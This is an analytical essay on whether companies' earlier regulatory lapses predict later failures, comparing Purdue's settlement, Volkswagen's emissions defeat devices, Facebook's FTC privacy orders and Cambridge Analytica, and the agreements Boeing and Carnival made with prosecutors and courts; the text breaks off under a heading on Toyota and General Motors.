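Arleo sentenced the company on 28 April 2026, more than five years after its plea. During about five hours of statements, many victims asked her to reject the agreed terms, but she accepted them. She called Purdue's conduct "a purposeful, intentional and sophisticated crime scheme". Opioids have been linked to more than 900,000 US deaths since 1999. That total includes deaths from heroin and illicit fentanyl, and nobody has established how many of the deaths resulted from the crimes Purdue admitted.

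The settlement took effect on 1 May 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026), it is worth $7.4 billion and permanently bars the Sacklers from selling opioids in the United States. The family paid more than $1.5 billion that day and Purdue paid about $900 million, with most of the rest due from the family over 15 years. Individual victims who can prove their claims can expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each. Purdue and the Sacklers must also publish more than 30 million documents, which may show whether anyone weighed the risk of a second conviction against the sales.

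Purdue no longer exists. Knoa Pharma, a new company whose board has no connection to Purdue, has taken over its manufacturing. It appointed Michael Goettler as chief executive from 6 July (Knoa Pharma, 2026). The settlement forbids Knoa to market opioids and puts it under an independent monitor. Knoa still makes Purdue's medicines, but it has different owners and no sales force promoting opioids, so Purdue's two convictions are a poor guide to how Knoa will behave.

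## A similar offence decades earlier: Volkswagen

In 1973, and again in 2015, US regulators caught Volkswagen selling cars with hidden equipment that cut back their pollution controls in ordinary driving. The two cases look very similar, but the decisions behind them were more than thirty years apart, a much longer gap than the 13 years between Purdue's two guilty pleas.

Two similar offences suggest a common cause only if the similarity would be surprising without one. All car makers must meet emission limits that can make their cars more expensive or less pleasant to drive, so emission offences tend to look alike whoever commits them. US regulators have caught several other manufacturers with similar equipment.

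An old offence is also informative only if the trait behind it is very durable. Suppose that some trait of Volkswagen caused the first offence and, to use an invented rate, had a 5% chance of disappearing each year. The chance of its lasting the 32 years from 1974 to 2006 would be only 19%. If the yearly chance of disappearing were 2%, the trait would have a 52% chance of lasting that long.

The equipment in both cases is called a defeat device, which makes the cases sound more alike than they were. The US Clean Air Act prohibits parts whose principal effect is to "bypass, defeat, or render inoperative" a car's emission controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016). A part can qualify without detecting an official test, so the term can cover both a switch that responds to cold weather and software that recognises when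 a car is being tested in a laboratory.

### The cases of 1973 and 2005

In July 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to car makers requiring them to report any defeat devices in their 1973 models. Volkswagen did not respond, according to a report by Gardella and Brunker for NBC News. It later reported such devices in its 1974 models, and the EPA refused to certify those models. Volkswagen only then acknowledged that it had sold about 25,000 cars from the 1973 model year with the same equipment.

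The devices were simple. Gardner Web's *VW Not the First to Rig Emissions Tests* describes two temperature-sensing switches that turned off part of the emission controls, and the Daily Herald's *Carmakers cheating on emissions almost as old as pollution tests* adds that they did so at low temperatures. A test in a warm laboratory would not have revealed the shutoff.

Volkswagen settled in March 1974 for $120,000 and admitted no wrongdoing. A spokesman said that the EPA had objected only to the company's inadequate description of the switches, and that relations with the agency were too important for a legal fight over "a matter of questionable significance". His account was self-serving but not absurd, since the rules were new and, as Gardner Web notes, some of the early cases in the industry involved differing interpretations of them. Still, Volkswagen had ignored a letter telling it what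 to report.

In the second case, Volkswagen reported a defect late. In the winter of 1999–2000 it received many warranty claims for cracked oxygen sensors, which are part of the emission controls. A manufacturer must report an emission defect within 15 working days of finding that it affects 25 vehicles of the same model year. According to the EPA's *2005 Volkswagen of America Settlement*, Volkswagen's American subsidiary took about a year and filed its report only after the agency had found the problem in a random test in May 2001. The subsidiary recalled 329,422 cars at a cost of $26 million, and in June 2005 it agreed to pay a $1.1 million penalty. It also spent about $660,000 on a better system for tracking and reporting defects.

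Both cases count as lapses, and the second ended about a year before Volkswagen's engineers began planning a much larger fraud.

### How the diesel fraud worked

Diesel engines use less fuel than petrol engines but produce more nitrogen oxides (NOx) and soot. Very hot combustion reduces the soot but creates more NOx, and cooler combustion does the opposite. Engineers can avoid this trade-off by cleaning the exhaust, but both main methods for removing NOx have drawbacks. One sprays a urea solution into the exhaust, which requires a tank, a pump and space in the car. The other traps the NOx and periodically uses extra fuel to remove it.

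The United States then tightened its limits. According to the EPA, the NOx standard for diesel cars had been 1.25 grams per mile, but Volkswagen had to certify its diesel Jetta to 0.07 grams. The EPA cautions that the two programmes are hard to compare exactly. In about 2006 Volkswagen began designing a new diesel engine for the American market, where management badly wanted to sell more cars. James Liang, an engineer who later pleaded guilty, admitted that he and his colleagues soon realised the engine could not satisfy both customers and the new limits, so they decided to cheat the test.

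The emissions test was easy to recognise because the car sits on rollers, called a dynamometer, while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. When Volkswagen's software detected that pattern, it ran the emission controls fully and the car passed. Otherwise it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Some employees disagreed with the plan. US prosecutors alleged that the head of engine development heard the disagreements at a meeting and told the team to go ahead.

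By 2012 parts were failing in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made the software check the steering wheel angle to help it recognise tests. Volkswagen installed the new software in customers' cars and told regulators that it was an improvement, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

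Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the study after reports that some European diesels were much dirtier in use than in tests. The results came out in March 2014. A BMW diesel in the study met its targets, so the American limits were technically achievable, although meeting them might have made Volkswagen's cars more expensive or less fuel-efficient.

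For the next 18 months, Volkswagen staff gave American regulators data and presentations that falsely blamed innocent technical faults, while the regulators ran their own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In early September 2015 the company admitted using a defeat device, according to a letter from California's regulator quoted by Warranty Week (2015). Volkswagen did not tell the EPA until November, after a second notice from the agency, that all its larger American diesels since 2009 had one too, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

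The financial pressure was mainly about sales, as at Purdue. An engine that met emissions limits would have needed more equipment or more fuel, so Volkswagen might have sold fewer cars. The harm is harder to see than in a crash or an explosion because it was spread thinly over millions of people. NOx contributes to smog and soot, which the EPA links to asthma and premature death.

### The cost and the convictions

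Volkswagen installed the software in about 590,000 cars in the United States and reportedly 11 million worldwide. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties on top of $17.5 billion in other American settlements reported by The Local, bringing the total to almost $22 billion in the United States alone. IAV, an engineering company that helped develop the software, agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million.

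German courts are still deciding which individuals were responsible. In 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and employees of fraud after a trial of almost four years. It sentenced two to several years in prison and gave the other two suspended sentences, but the verdict is under appeal. Another trial, of six former managers and employees, opened there on 24 November 2026, according to *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (Knauth, 2026). Prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the device and failing to stop production and sales. The case covers more than nine million cars, and the court has scheduled hearings until December 2028.

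In October 2026 an appeal court in Celle overturned Volkswagen's 2021 civil settlement with Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* (2026) reports that Stadler was to pay €4.1 million, although the damage attributed to him was about €300 million.

### What would have had to persist

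Three days after the EPA made its accusation public, Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, issued a statement titled *Volkswagen Emissions Defeat Devices Violate EPA Emissions Rules*. In it, Ditlow (2015) called Volkswagen "a recidivist emission control violator" and pointed out that it had promised in the 1970s to obey the law. The label is fair if it means only that Volkswagen offended more than once, but the first offence could have predicted the second only if something at the company lasted from 1973 to 2006.

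Different people were involved in the two offences. The six managers and employees whom American prosecutors charged in January 2017 were aged 48 to 69, so in 1973 the oldest was in his mid-twenties and the youngest was a small child. Liang joined Volkswagen in 1983. There is no evidence that an older colleague told him how the company used to deal with the EPA, though one could have. The engineering was also entirely different, so nobody in 2006 could have reused the old design.

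**Ownership** was only partly the same in both periods. The German state of Lower Saxony held a large stake throughout, but the federal government, another major shareholder in 1973, sold its shares in 1988. A continuing shareholder would matter only if it had encouraged or tolerated the cheating, and the American criminal case was against the company and its staff, not its owners. The argument that ownership was a cause is therefore much weaker here than at Purdue.

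**Culture** is the most popular explanation, and it has some support, since Volkswagen told the EPA too little or too late in all three cases. But an unanswered letter, a late defect report and 18 months of lies differ greatly in seriousness. The EPA also depends on manufacturers to disclose their equipment and defects, so non-disclosure is a common reason for penalising any manufacturer. Volkswagen maintained that the diesel fraud went against its values. A guilty company could be expected to say that, but the disagreements at the meeting do suggest that not everyone in the engine department readily accepted cheating.

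The courts may yet produce better evidence. Brahmann (2026), in *VW-Dieselskandal*, wrote that the German trials showed responsibility was still unresolved. If senior managers knew of the device and let its use continue, that would support an explanation based on how Volkswagen was run in those years, but we would still learn little from it about how the company was run in 1973.

The third possibility is that Volkswagen regarded **fines as a business cost**. The 1974 penalty was $4.80 per car and the 2005 penalty about $3.30. After the diesel fraud, criminal and civil penalties were roughly $7,300 per American car, excluding compensation to owners. A manager who extrapolated from the first two penalties would have badly underestimated the third. Volkswagen's remark about "questionable significance" also suggests it did not take the first case very seriously.

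But nobody has produced evidence that the engineers of 2006 knew about the 1974 fine, let alone relied on it. They and their competitors had more recent reasons to expect leniency. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government once sued Toyota for $58 billion over environmental violations and settled for terms that included a $34 million penalty. If managers throughout the industry expected small fines, the cause was weak enforcement, not anything peculiar to Volkswagen. In the 2005 case, the recall also cost Volkswagen over 20 times as much as the fine.

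Continuity is much easier to find within the diesel fraud itself. According to US prosecutors, engineers explained the device in July 2012 to two managers, one of whom had become head of engine development only the previous October. Both encouraged the engineers to keep hiding it. The fraud could outlast a change of manager because the cars were already on the road, and stopping would have meant explaining them to regulators. Someone who knew about the 2006 decision could have predicted the 2014 concealment with some confidence. Nothing comparable connects 1973 with 2006, because Volkswagen had agreed to remove the old switches, as Biesecker (2015) reports in *VW just the latest in long history of cheating car companies*.

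### What the resemblance was worth

The 1973 case may still have mattered for punishment. The Clean Air Act requires courts to consider a company's history of compliance when they set a civil penalty, and a judge can reasonably be stricter with a company that has had a warning. Volkswagen could therefore have deserved a harsher penalty even if the first offence did not make the second more likely.

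For someone forecasting Volkswagen's behaviour in 2006, the late sensor report was better evidence than the old switches, though still weak. It was recent and concerned the company's duty to tell the EPA about emission problems. But the American subsidiary had been slow to report a defect that was already lighting up dashboard warning lamps, which gave little reason to expect engineers in Germany to design a secret program to deceive the agency.

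The old case was more useful as a lesson about testing. It showed that a car could pass in the laboratory and pollute more on the road, and that a regulator who relied on manufacturers' descriptions might not find out. By 2006 the obvious way to apply the lesson was to measure emissions in ordinary driving, but the EPA's own surveillance programme tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, in a laboratory. The researchers who eventually tested Volkswagen's cars on the road were following up a general suspicion about European diesels, and would have had the same reason to do so if Volkswagen had had a clean record.

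## Breaking a promise to a regulator: Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook settled privacy cases with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2012 and 2019. The two cases were more closely linked than Volkswagen's two large emissions cases, which were decades apart and involved different equipment. Both Facebook cases concerned much the same practice, under the same chief executive, and in the first settlement Facebook had promised in writing not to mislead its users about that practice.

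A promise of this kind is more specific than a general rule. The US ban on deceptive business practices applies to every company, and a company can often argue about what counts as deceptive. Once a regulator has caught a company and the company has agreed to stop, both sides know which conduct they mean. If the company repeats it, it cannot easily plead ignorance, as with Purdue's second conviction. Companies make similar promises to criminal prosecutors, and AI developers publish their own commitments.

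### The order of 2012

In November 2011, the FTC announced its first complaint against Facebook, which had eight counts. It alleged that Facebook had made some private information public without warning, shared data with advertisers after promising not to, and left photos accessible after users deleted their accounts. Facebook had also awarded a "Verified Apps" badge to about 254 apps, for a fee of up to $375, without checking their security any more closely than that of other apps.

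The first count is the most relevant to what followed. Users could restrict their information to "Only Friends", but Facebook still passed it to the developers of any apps those friends used.

Facebook settled without admitting a violation. The resulting consent order became final in August 2012 and was to last 20 years. It required Facebook to:

- tell the truth about how far users could control their information and which outsiders could see it
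- get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings
- run a privacy programme that addressed foreseeable risks
- hire an outside professional to assess that programme every two years

The order imposed no fine, but each later violation could cost Facebook up to $16,000. It did not ban apps from collecting data about users' friends.

### How one app reached 87 million people

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), which draws on Facebook's internal documents, gives the fullest account of how this collection worked. From April 2010, anyone installing an app saw a screen asking for permission to share certain data. If they agreed, the developer could collect their data and their friends' birthdays, hometowns, photos, work histories and "likes". Facebook did not ask the friends, who could refuse only by changing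 one of two settings on a separate page about apps. People who used no apps had little reason to open that page, and one of the settings also stopped users from using any apps themselves. Very few users changed either setting.

In 2014 a developer named Aleksandr Kogan collected data in this way through a personality quiz, "thisisyourdigitallife", which about 270,000 people reportedly installed. According to EPIC (2018), a privacy group, data on 87 million people ended up with Cambridge Analytica, or roughly 320 people for every installation. Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting firm that wanted to target messages at American voters based on their personalities.

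By August 2013, Facebook knew that this kind of access was risky and had decided to end it. The next month it audited a set of apps and found one that had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. An employee remarked that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". Facebook announced the change in April 2014 but let existing apps keep their access for another year. Chopra (2019) points out in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that Kogan's app was one of them. If Facebook had acted on its decision within a few months, Kogan might have collected far less.

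Facebook discovered in late 2015 that Kogan had sold the data, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* reports that Facebook asked Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data and says it believed the firm had done so. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later said that Kogan and the firm had formally certified the deletion. Facebook could hardly have confirmed this from its own records. When it investigated apps in 2018, it could not work out where most of the data had gone after leaving its systems. It did not tell the affected users until the spring of 2018, after press reports about the firm.

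### What Facebook told users, and why developers kept their access

| Date | What Facebook told users | What developers could do |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | A warning on the privacy page that friends can share your information with apps | Collect friends' data by default |
| December 2012 | No warning, but a new "Privacy Shortcuts" tool | The same |
| April 2014 | Apps will no longer be able to collect friends' data | Existing apps could continue for a year |
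| April 2015 | The access has ended | More than two dozen favoured developers kept it, some until June 2018 |

Facebook removed the warning from its main privacy page about four months after the order became final. The Justice Department therefore accused it in a complaint of "the very same conduct" that had led to the order. The complaint never mentions Cambridge Analytica, so the case that Facebook broke its promise does not depend on the scandal that prompted the investigation.

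Facebook had a commercial reason to keep developers happy. It went public in 2012 and told investors that it would become a major player on mobile phones. Popular apps kept people on Facebook, where they saw more advertising, and some developers gave Facebook data in return. Chopra bases part of this account on press reports, but the internal documents support it. In 2013 Facebook considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking those that spent more to confirm that they needed the data. It also weighed a developer's financial value when deciding how severely and how quickly to punish policy violations.

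The cost pressure at Facebook came from revenue, as it did at Purdue and Volkswagen. Revenue was not the only influence, since Facebook eventually cut off most developers. But when staff prepared that change, they checked which of the affected apps bought advertising or brought in other revenue.

### What the outside assessments missed

Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy programme, according to the Daily Herald. PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (Ortutay, 2018) reported that Facebook had learned of the transfer to Cambridge Analytica during those two years. The public version of PwC's report is heavily redacted, so it is unclear whether PwC knew about the transfer or thought it outside the scope of its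 work.

Part of the problem was the type of assessment. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, both chose a model called attestation. It works roughly like this:

1. The company's managers describe their privacy controls and choose the criteria for judging them.
2. The assessor looks for evidence that the controls exist and operate as described.
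3. The assessor certifies the programme against the managers' own criteria.

Gray quotes one security expert who compares this to athletes designing their own high-jump bar, and another who contrasts it with a stricter audit. An assessor might check that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, whereas an auditor would try to set a weak one. Gray argues that privacy violations usually come from things a company has overlooked or not disclosed, which an assessor who starts from the managers' claims will rarely find.

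Facebook did not tell its assessor, PwC, that it punished developers partly according to their financial value, and none of the assessments mentioned the practice. An assessor with a better method might have found it by comparing how Facebook treated large and small advertisers. PwC's failure to report it is therefore evidence against both Facebook and the assessment method. The public version of Google's first assessment likewise does not mention a violation that the FTC later found in the period it covered. Two companies are a small sample, but the Google case makes it less likely that the problem was limited to Facebook or PwC.

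The FTC was slow to compensate for these weaknesses. The order required Facebook to send it the first assessment, but later ones only on request. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to oversee privacy "on the cheap". Yet an investigator with two accounts and a simple app could easily have tested the central promise without an assessor. They could have restricted a post on one account to friends, installed the app on the friend's account, and checked whether the app could read the post.

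Facebook's dealings with developers had the same weakness. Developers ticked a box to accept Facebook's policies, and Facebook generally did not check the developers before releasing data to them. Facebook relied on developers' word, PwC relied heavily on Facebook's, and the FTC relied on PwC's. A false or incomplete statement from a developer could therefore reach the FTC under PwC's name.

### The $5 billion settlement

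In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere, according to the FTC (2019). That was about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The government alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about their settings, secretly preserving some developers' access and failing to run a reasonable privacy programme. It also alleged that Facebook had implied facial recognition was off unless users turned it on, although about 60 million users had an older setting that was on by default. The government separately charged Facebook under the general law on deception with using phone numbers for advertising after asking for them as a security measure.

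The new order addressed some of the faults in the old assessments. The assessor now had to gather and test evidence independently and could not rely mainly on what managers said. The FTC could remove the assessor. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance every quarter and faced personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. The order also created a privacy committee of independent directors.

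The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two, with Republicans in favor and Democrats against. Chopra objected that Facebook could still decide for itself how much data to collect, as long as it documented the decision. He compared this to ordering car makers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts without making them install any. He also opposed immunity for Facebook's officers and directors, and noted that his colleagues had not cited a single deposition of Zuckerberg. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, thought the FTC should have gone to court, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine we should have taken Facebook to court*. Facebook's share price had risen when news of the fine leaked, which suggests that investors had expected worse.

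The FTC replied that a judge would probably not have imposed a larger penalty, because judges compare a case with earlier ones. Chopra believed Facebook's potential liability, including civil penalties and its illegal gains, was probably far greater than $5 billion. He also criticised the majority for citing no analysis of those gains. Without one, it is hard to say whether breaking the promise was profitable.

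### Was this a safety failure at all?

Facebook's rules at the time allowed Kogan to collect the data, through the same route that the FTC had described in 2011. He broke Facebook's terms by selling it, and the FTC brought separate cases against him and Cambridge Analytica. Facebook was responsible for giving unvetted developers access to data about people who had never heard of those developers, though not for Kogan's dishonesty.

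The broken promise may not have caused the scandal. If Facebook had kept its warning, Kogan could still have collected the data, and most users would probably still have left the default setting alone. Better checks on developers might have stopped him, but a developer can also lie when applying. The removal of the warning and the sale to Cambridge Analytica look more like two results of Facebook's policy of generous access than cause and effect.

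The access also began before the first complaint and continued after it. As with Purdue's deception of the Drug Enforcement Administration, this is a company failing to stop, not a small lapse growing into a different and larger failure. It still supports a forecast, because someone who read the FTC's first count in 2011 would have known which promise to check.

The other objection is that the harm was to privacy, not life. The 2011 complaint alleged threats to users' "health and safety", partly because strangers might infer where people lived, but it did not describe any deaths or injuries. It is unclear whether Cambridge Analytica's profiles changed anyone's vote. The exposure was large and so was the penalty, but this was a costly safety failure only if privacy counts as a kind of safety. Otherwise it was a compliance failure, and is weak evidence about how a company would handle a hazard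 that could kill people, since managers may take more care when lives are at stake. It is better evidence about whether companies keep promises that are expensive to keep and that nobody checks.

### Disputes since 2019

The new type of assessment was more critical. The consulting firm Protiviti reviewed the first six months under the new order and found significant "gaps and weaknesses", according to Swift (2021), in *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Protiviti also credited Facebook with building a suitably comprehensive framework. More faults were to be expected because the programme was new and larger than the one PwC had assessed, but reporting faults gives a regulator something to follow up. Protti (2021), in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, wrote for the company that the agreement had already improved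 virtually every aspect of its approach to privacy.

The FTC later tried to revise the order, and Meta, as Facebook renamed itself in 2021, went to court to stop it. In January 2024 a federal judge refused to halt the FTC's attempt while Meta appealed (Law360, *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc*). That April Meta told the FTC that it had "more than satisfied" the order's privacy programme requirements (Meta, 2024). The two sides were still arguing in November 2026, when Meta's lawyer said only the court had jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

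States have obtained much larger sums. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by nearly every US state and territory (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*). Those claims mainly concerned harm to children, although they included the collection of children's data. Cambridge Analytica was more directly at issue in New Mexico, where a judge ruled in October that Meta must pay $25 billion for false statements about its privacy practices, including some made after the scandal (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). The judge applied different law to different statements, but the award is five times the penalty that the FTC had thought a court was unlikely to exceed.

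## Agreements and probation as a test of a company's promises

Facebook made its promises to a civil regulator, but companies accused of crimes often make similar promises to prosecutors or judges, usually for two to five years. These companies are useful to study because researchers can select them at the point when the authorities catch them, before anyone knows how they will behave afterwards. In principle, a researcher could list every company that signed such an agreement in a given year, follow them all for a decade, and count how many failed again.

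Studying agreements and probation would test only part of the claim about small lapses. Prosecutors seldom charge a company over something trivial, so these settlements often follow a costly failure, as BP's guilty plea followed the Texas City explosion. Prosecutors also give credit for cooperation, so the companies that get lenient terms may be better run than those that don't.

### How the settlements work

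| Settlement | What happens to the charge | Who decides whether the company broke the terms | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors file it, then drop it if the company keeps the terms | Prosecutors | They resume the case |
| Non-prosecution agreement | Prosecutors usually never file it | Prosecutors | They file it |
| Guilty plea with probation | The court convicts the company | A judge | More conditions, longer probation or a new sentence |

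A company can break a deferred prosecution agreement without committing another crime, for instance by failing to set up a compliance programme. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing let prosecutors alone decide whether the company had breached it. They had to give Boeing written notice and 30 days to respond, and they could declare a breach up to six months after the agreement expired. Boeing had admitted the facts and promised not to dispute them, so prosecutors could have used its admission at any trial.

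Probation gives more power to a judge, though the judge may not use it to much effect, as Alsup admitted after supervising PG&E.

Any of the three settlements can include an outside monitor, who checks whether the company is keeping its promises and reports to prosecutors or the court. In *Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*, Monaco (2021) said that settlements depend on trusting a company to police itself, and that monitors are an option when there is little basis for that trust. She withdrew earlier guidance suggesting that monitors should be exceptional.

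### What Boeing promised in 2021

On 7 January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the case for three years. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets pilot training. The group believed that MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, could activate only in an unusual high-speed turn. The pilots knew by November 2016 that it could also activate at low speed but concealed this.

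Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion: a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $500 million for the families of the dead, and $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, minus anything Boeing had already paid them. The penalty equalled Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine that only cancels the gain deters little on its own, but the compensation made this offence much more expensive.

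The agreement listed Boeing's 1989 conviction over confidential military planning documents, its 2006 non-prosecution agreement over procurement fraud, and its 2015 settlement with the FAA. None of these earlier cases increased the calculated fine.

In return for the deferral, Boeing promised to run a programme to prevent and detect fraud "throughout its operations" and to report on its own progress at least every three months. Prosecutors decided against a monitor, partly because they thought the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. They also noted that other employees had told different FAA staff about the change to MCAS. Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, told employees in a memo that he was confident the conduct did not reflect "the culture or character of our company", according to Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy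 fraud charge*.

### The blowout and the breach

The panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines 737 MAX on 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term ended. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded its removal, although Boeing's rules required a record.

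On 14 May 2024 prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. They gave detailed reasons a year later, in an attachment to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing must certify to the FAA that each aircraft matches its approved design, and it relies on factory records to do so. Prosecutors described three problems that could make those certificates false:

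- **Work out of order.** If workers miss a step in assembly, someone has to do it later, when it is harder and may mean taking out parts already installed. Between 2021 and 2023 Boeing's own assessments identified this as a risk that could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. Senior executives nevertheless gave priority to moving aircraft through the factories.
- **Missing removal records.** Boeing received numerous reports that workers had broken its rules on recording the removal of parts. The FAA had taken formal or informal action over the same rules many times since 2019.
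- **False stamps.** Mechanics and inspectors stamp a record to confirm that they have completed a task. Boeing received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping. In about April 2024 it told prosecutors that workers at its 787 factory in South Carolina had stamped tasks that they had not completed.

These problems closely resemble some of the lapses behind the 2015 settlement, such as the supplier's false records for cargo doors and the wires that Boeing's workers kept leaving out. If prosecutors are right about the executives, there was cost pressure too. The parallel is better evidence of a lasting weakness in Boeing's factories than of any link to MCAS, which did not result from a manufacturing defect.

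Boeing denied breaking its promise. "We believe that we have honored the terms of that agreement," it said, according to Quartz. It later accepted only that the attachment represented the prosecutors' views. The prosecutors acknowledged that Boeing had taken considerable steps to improve, including new procedures and training for dealing with regulators. It had appointed its first global chief compliance officer in 2020. The prosecutors also found that the workers responsible for the false stamps had not understood the rules, which suggests poor training more than a plan to deceive. They mainly faulted Boeing for not extending its anti-fraud programme far enough into its factories.

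It is unclear whether prosecutors would have declared a breach without the blowout. MPR News' *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution* (2024) notes that their letter to the court did not mention the blowout. But Fortune (2024) reported that the charge had seemed headed for permanent dismissal until the blowout. Most of the problems in the attachment predated the accident. If the bolts had been in place, Boeing might have completed the agreement successfully with its factories in much the same condition.

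If prosecutors look harder for breaches after an accident, companies that have accidents will have more breaches on record, even if other companies kept their promises no better. Breach findings would then be a less useful test of whether companies keep their promises.

### From a guilty plea to a consultant

In mid-2024 prosecutors gave Boeing a choice between pleading guilty and going to trial, Fortune reported, and Boeing chose to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement that December, according to OPB's *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes* (2024). He objected that it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor, and that the choice had to follow the Justice Department's diversity policy. Boeing could also have vetoed one of the government's six candidates, according to ABC News' *US judge rejects Boeing's plea deal in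 a conspiracy case*. O'Connor did not object to the proposed fine, spending or length of probation, according to Fortune (2025).

The judge set a trial for June 2025, but prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing on 29 May and asked him to dismiss the charge.

| | Agreement of January 2021 | Plea of July 2024, rejected | Agreement of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
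| Length | Three years | Three years' probation | Two years |
| Total criminal fine | $243.6 million | Up to $487.2 million | $487.2 million |
| Outside check | None | Monitor chosen by the government | Consultant chosen by Boeing |

Boeing received credit for the $243.6 million it had already paid and owed another $243.6 million. It also agreed to pay the victims' families another $444.5 million and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The breach cost it about $1.1 billion, although some of that paid for improvements to its own business. The families also won a meeting with the board, which at least 80% of the directors had to attend in person.

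O'Connor granted the dismissal in November 2025 but severely criticised the agreement. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he noted that the government had first maintained that Boeing needed an independent monitor because it could not reform itself, and later that Boeing could reform with the help of a consultant it had picked. He agreed with the objecting families that the deal would not secure enough accountability to keep passengers safe. He also called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since it had a signed confession. But case law allowed him to refuse the dismissal only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no real reasons or neglected the victims' rights, and he found that they had done none of these.

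The prosecutors explained their change of mind by citing improvements at Boeing since the breach and the FAA's promise to continue the closer oversight it had begun in January 2024. Some of the families supported the agreement. The FAA may also be better qualified than a fraud monitor to judge whether workers are installing bolts. Still, the FAA had overseen Boeing throughout the earlier agreement, and using a consultant instead of a monitor removed an independent check soon after Boeing had, in the prosecutors' view, failed to supervise itself.

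Some families appealed and lost. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit ruled that the families' challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had released prosecutors from it. The judges also held that they could not review the merits of the dismissal in these proceedings. Prosecutors can still refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement. In May 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September payments from the families' fund were about to begin. Each victim's estate is due an equal share, nearly $1.3 million before any investment income.

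The new agreement runs until at least May 2027, so it is too early to judge whether Boeing has kept it.

### Carnival's violations on probation

Carnival, the cruise company, pleaded guilty in 2002 to falsifying records of oily waste. In December 2016 its subsidiary Princess Cruise Lines agreed to plead guilty to seven felonies and pay $40 million, after engineers on one of its ships used a hidden pipe to dump oily waste at sea and covered it up. A newly hired engineer had reported them in 2013. Princess began five years of probation in April 2017, with a court-appointed monitor and outside auditors who inspected ships across Carnival's brands.

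In June 2019 Princess and Carnival admitted six violations of probation and agreed to pay another $20 million. One ship had discharged plastic mixed with food waste in the Bahamas, and staff on two ships had falsified training records. Carnival had also secretly sent teams to prepare ships for the auditors' visits. In January 2022 Princess admitted a further violation, because the company had not given its internal investigators the independence the court required, and agreed to pay $1 million.

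The secret preparations are the most worrying violation for anyone using a company's record to forecast its behavior, because they made the audits less informative. They also show the value of a court that can punish interference. Dumping waste is cheaper than paying to unload it in port, and that incentive was the same in 2002 and 2013. Carnival's violations continued on probation, but they did less visible harm than the earlier dumping and did not grow into a larger failure.

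### Toyota and General Motors

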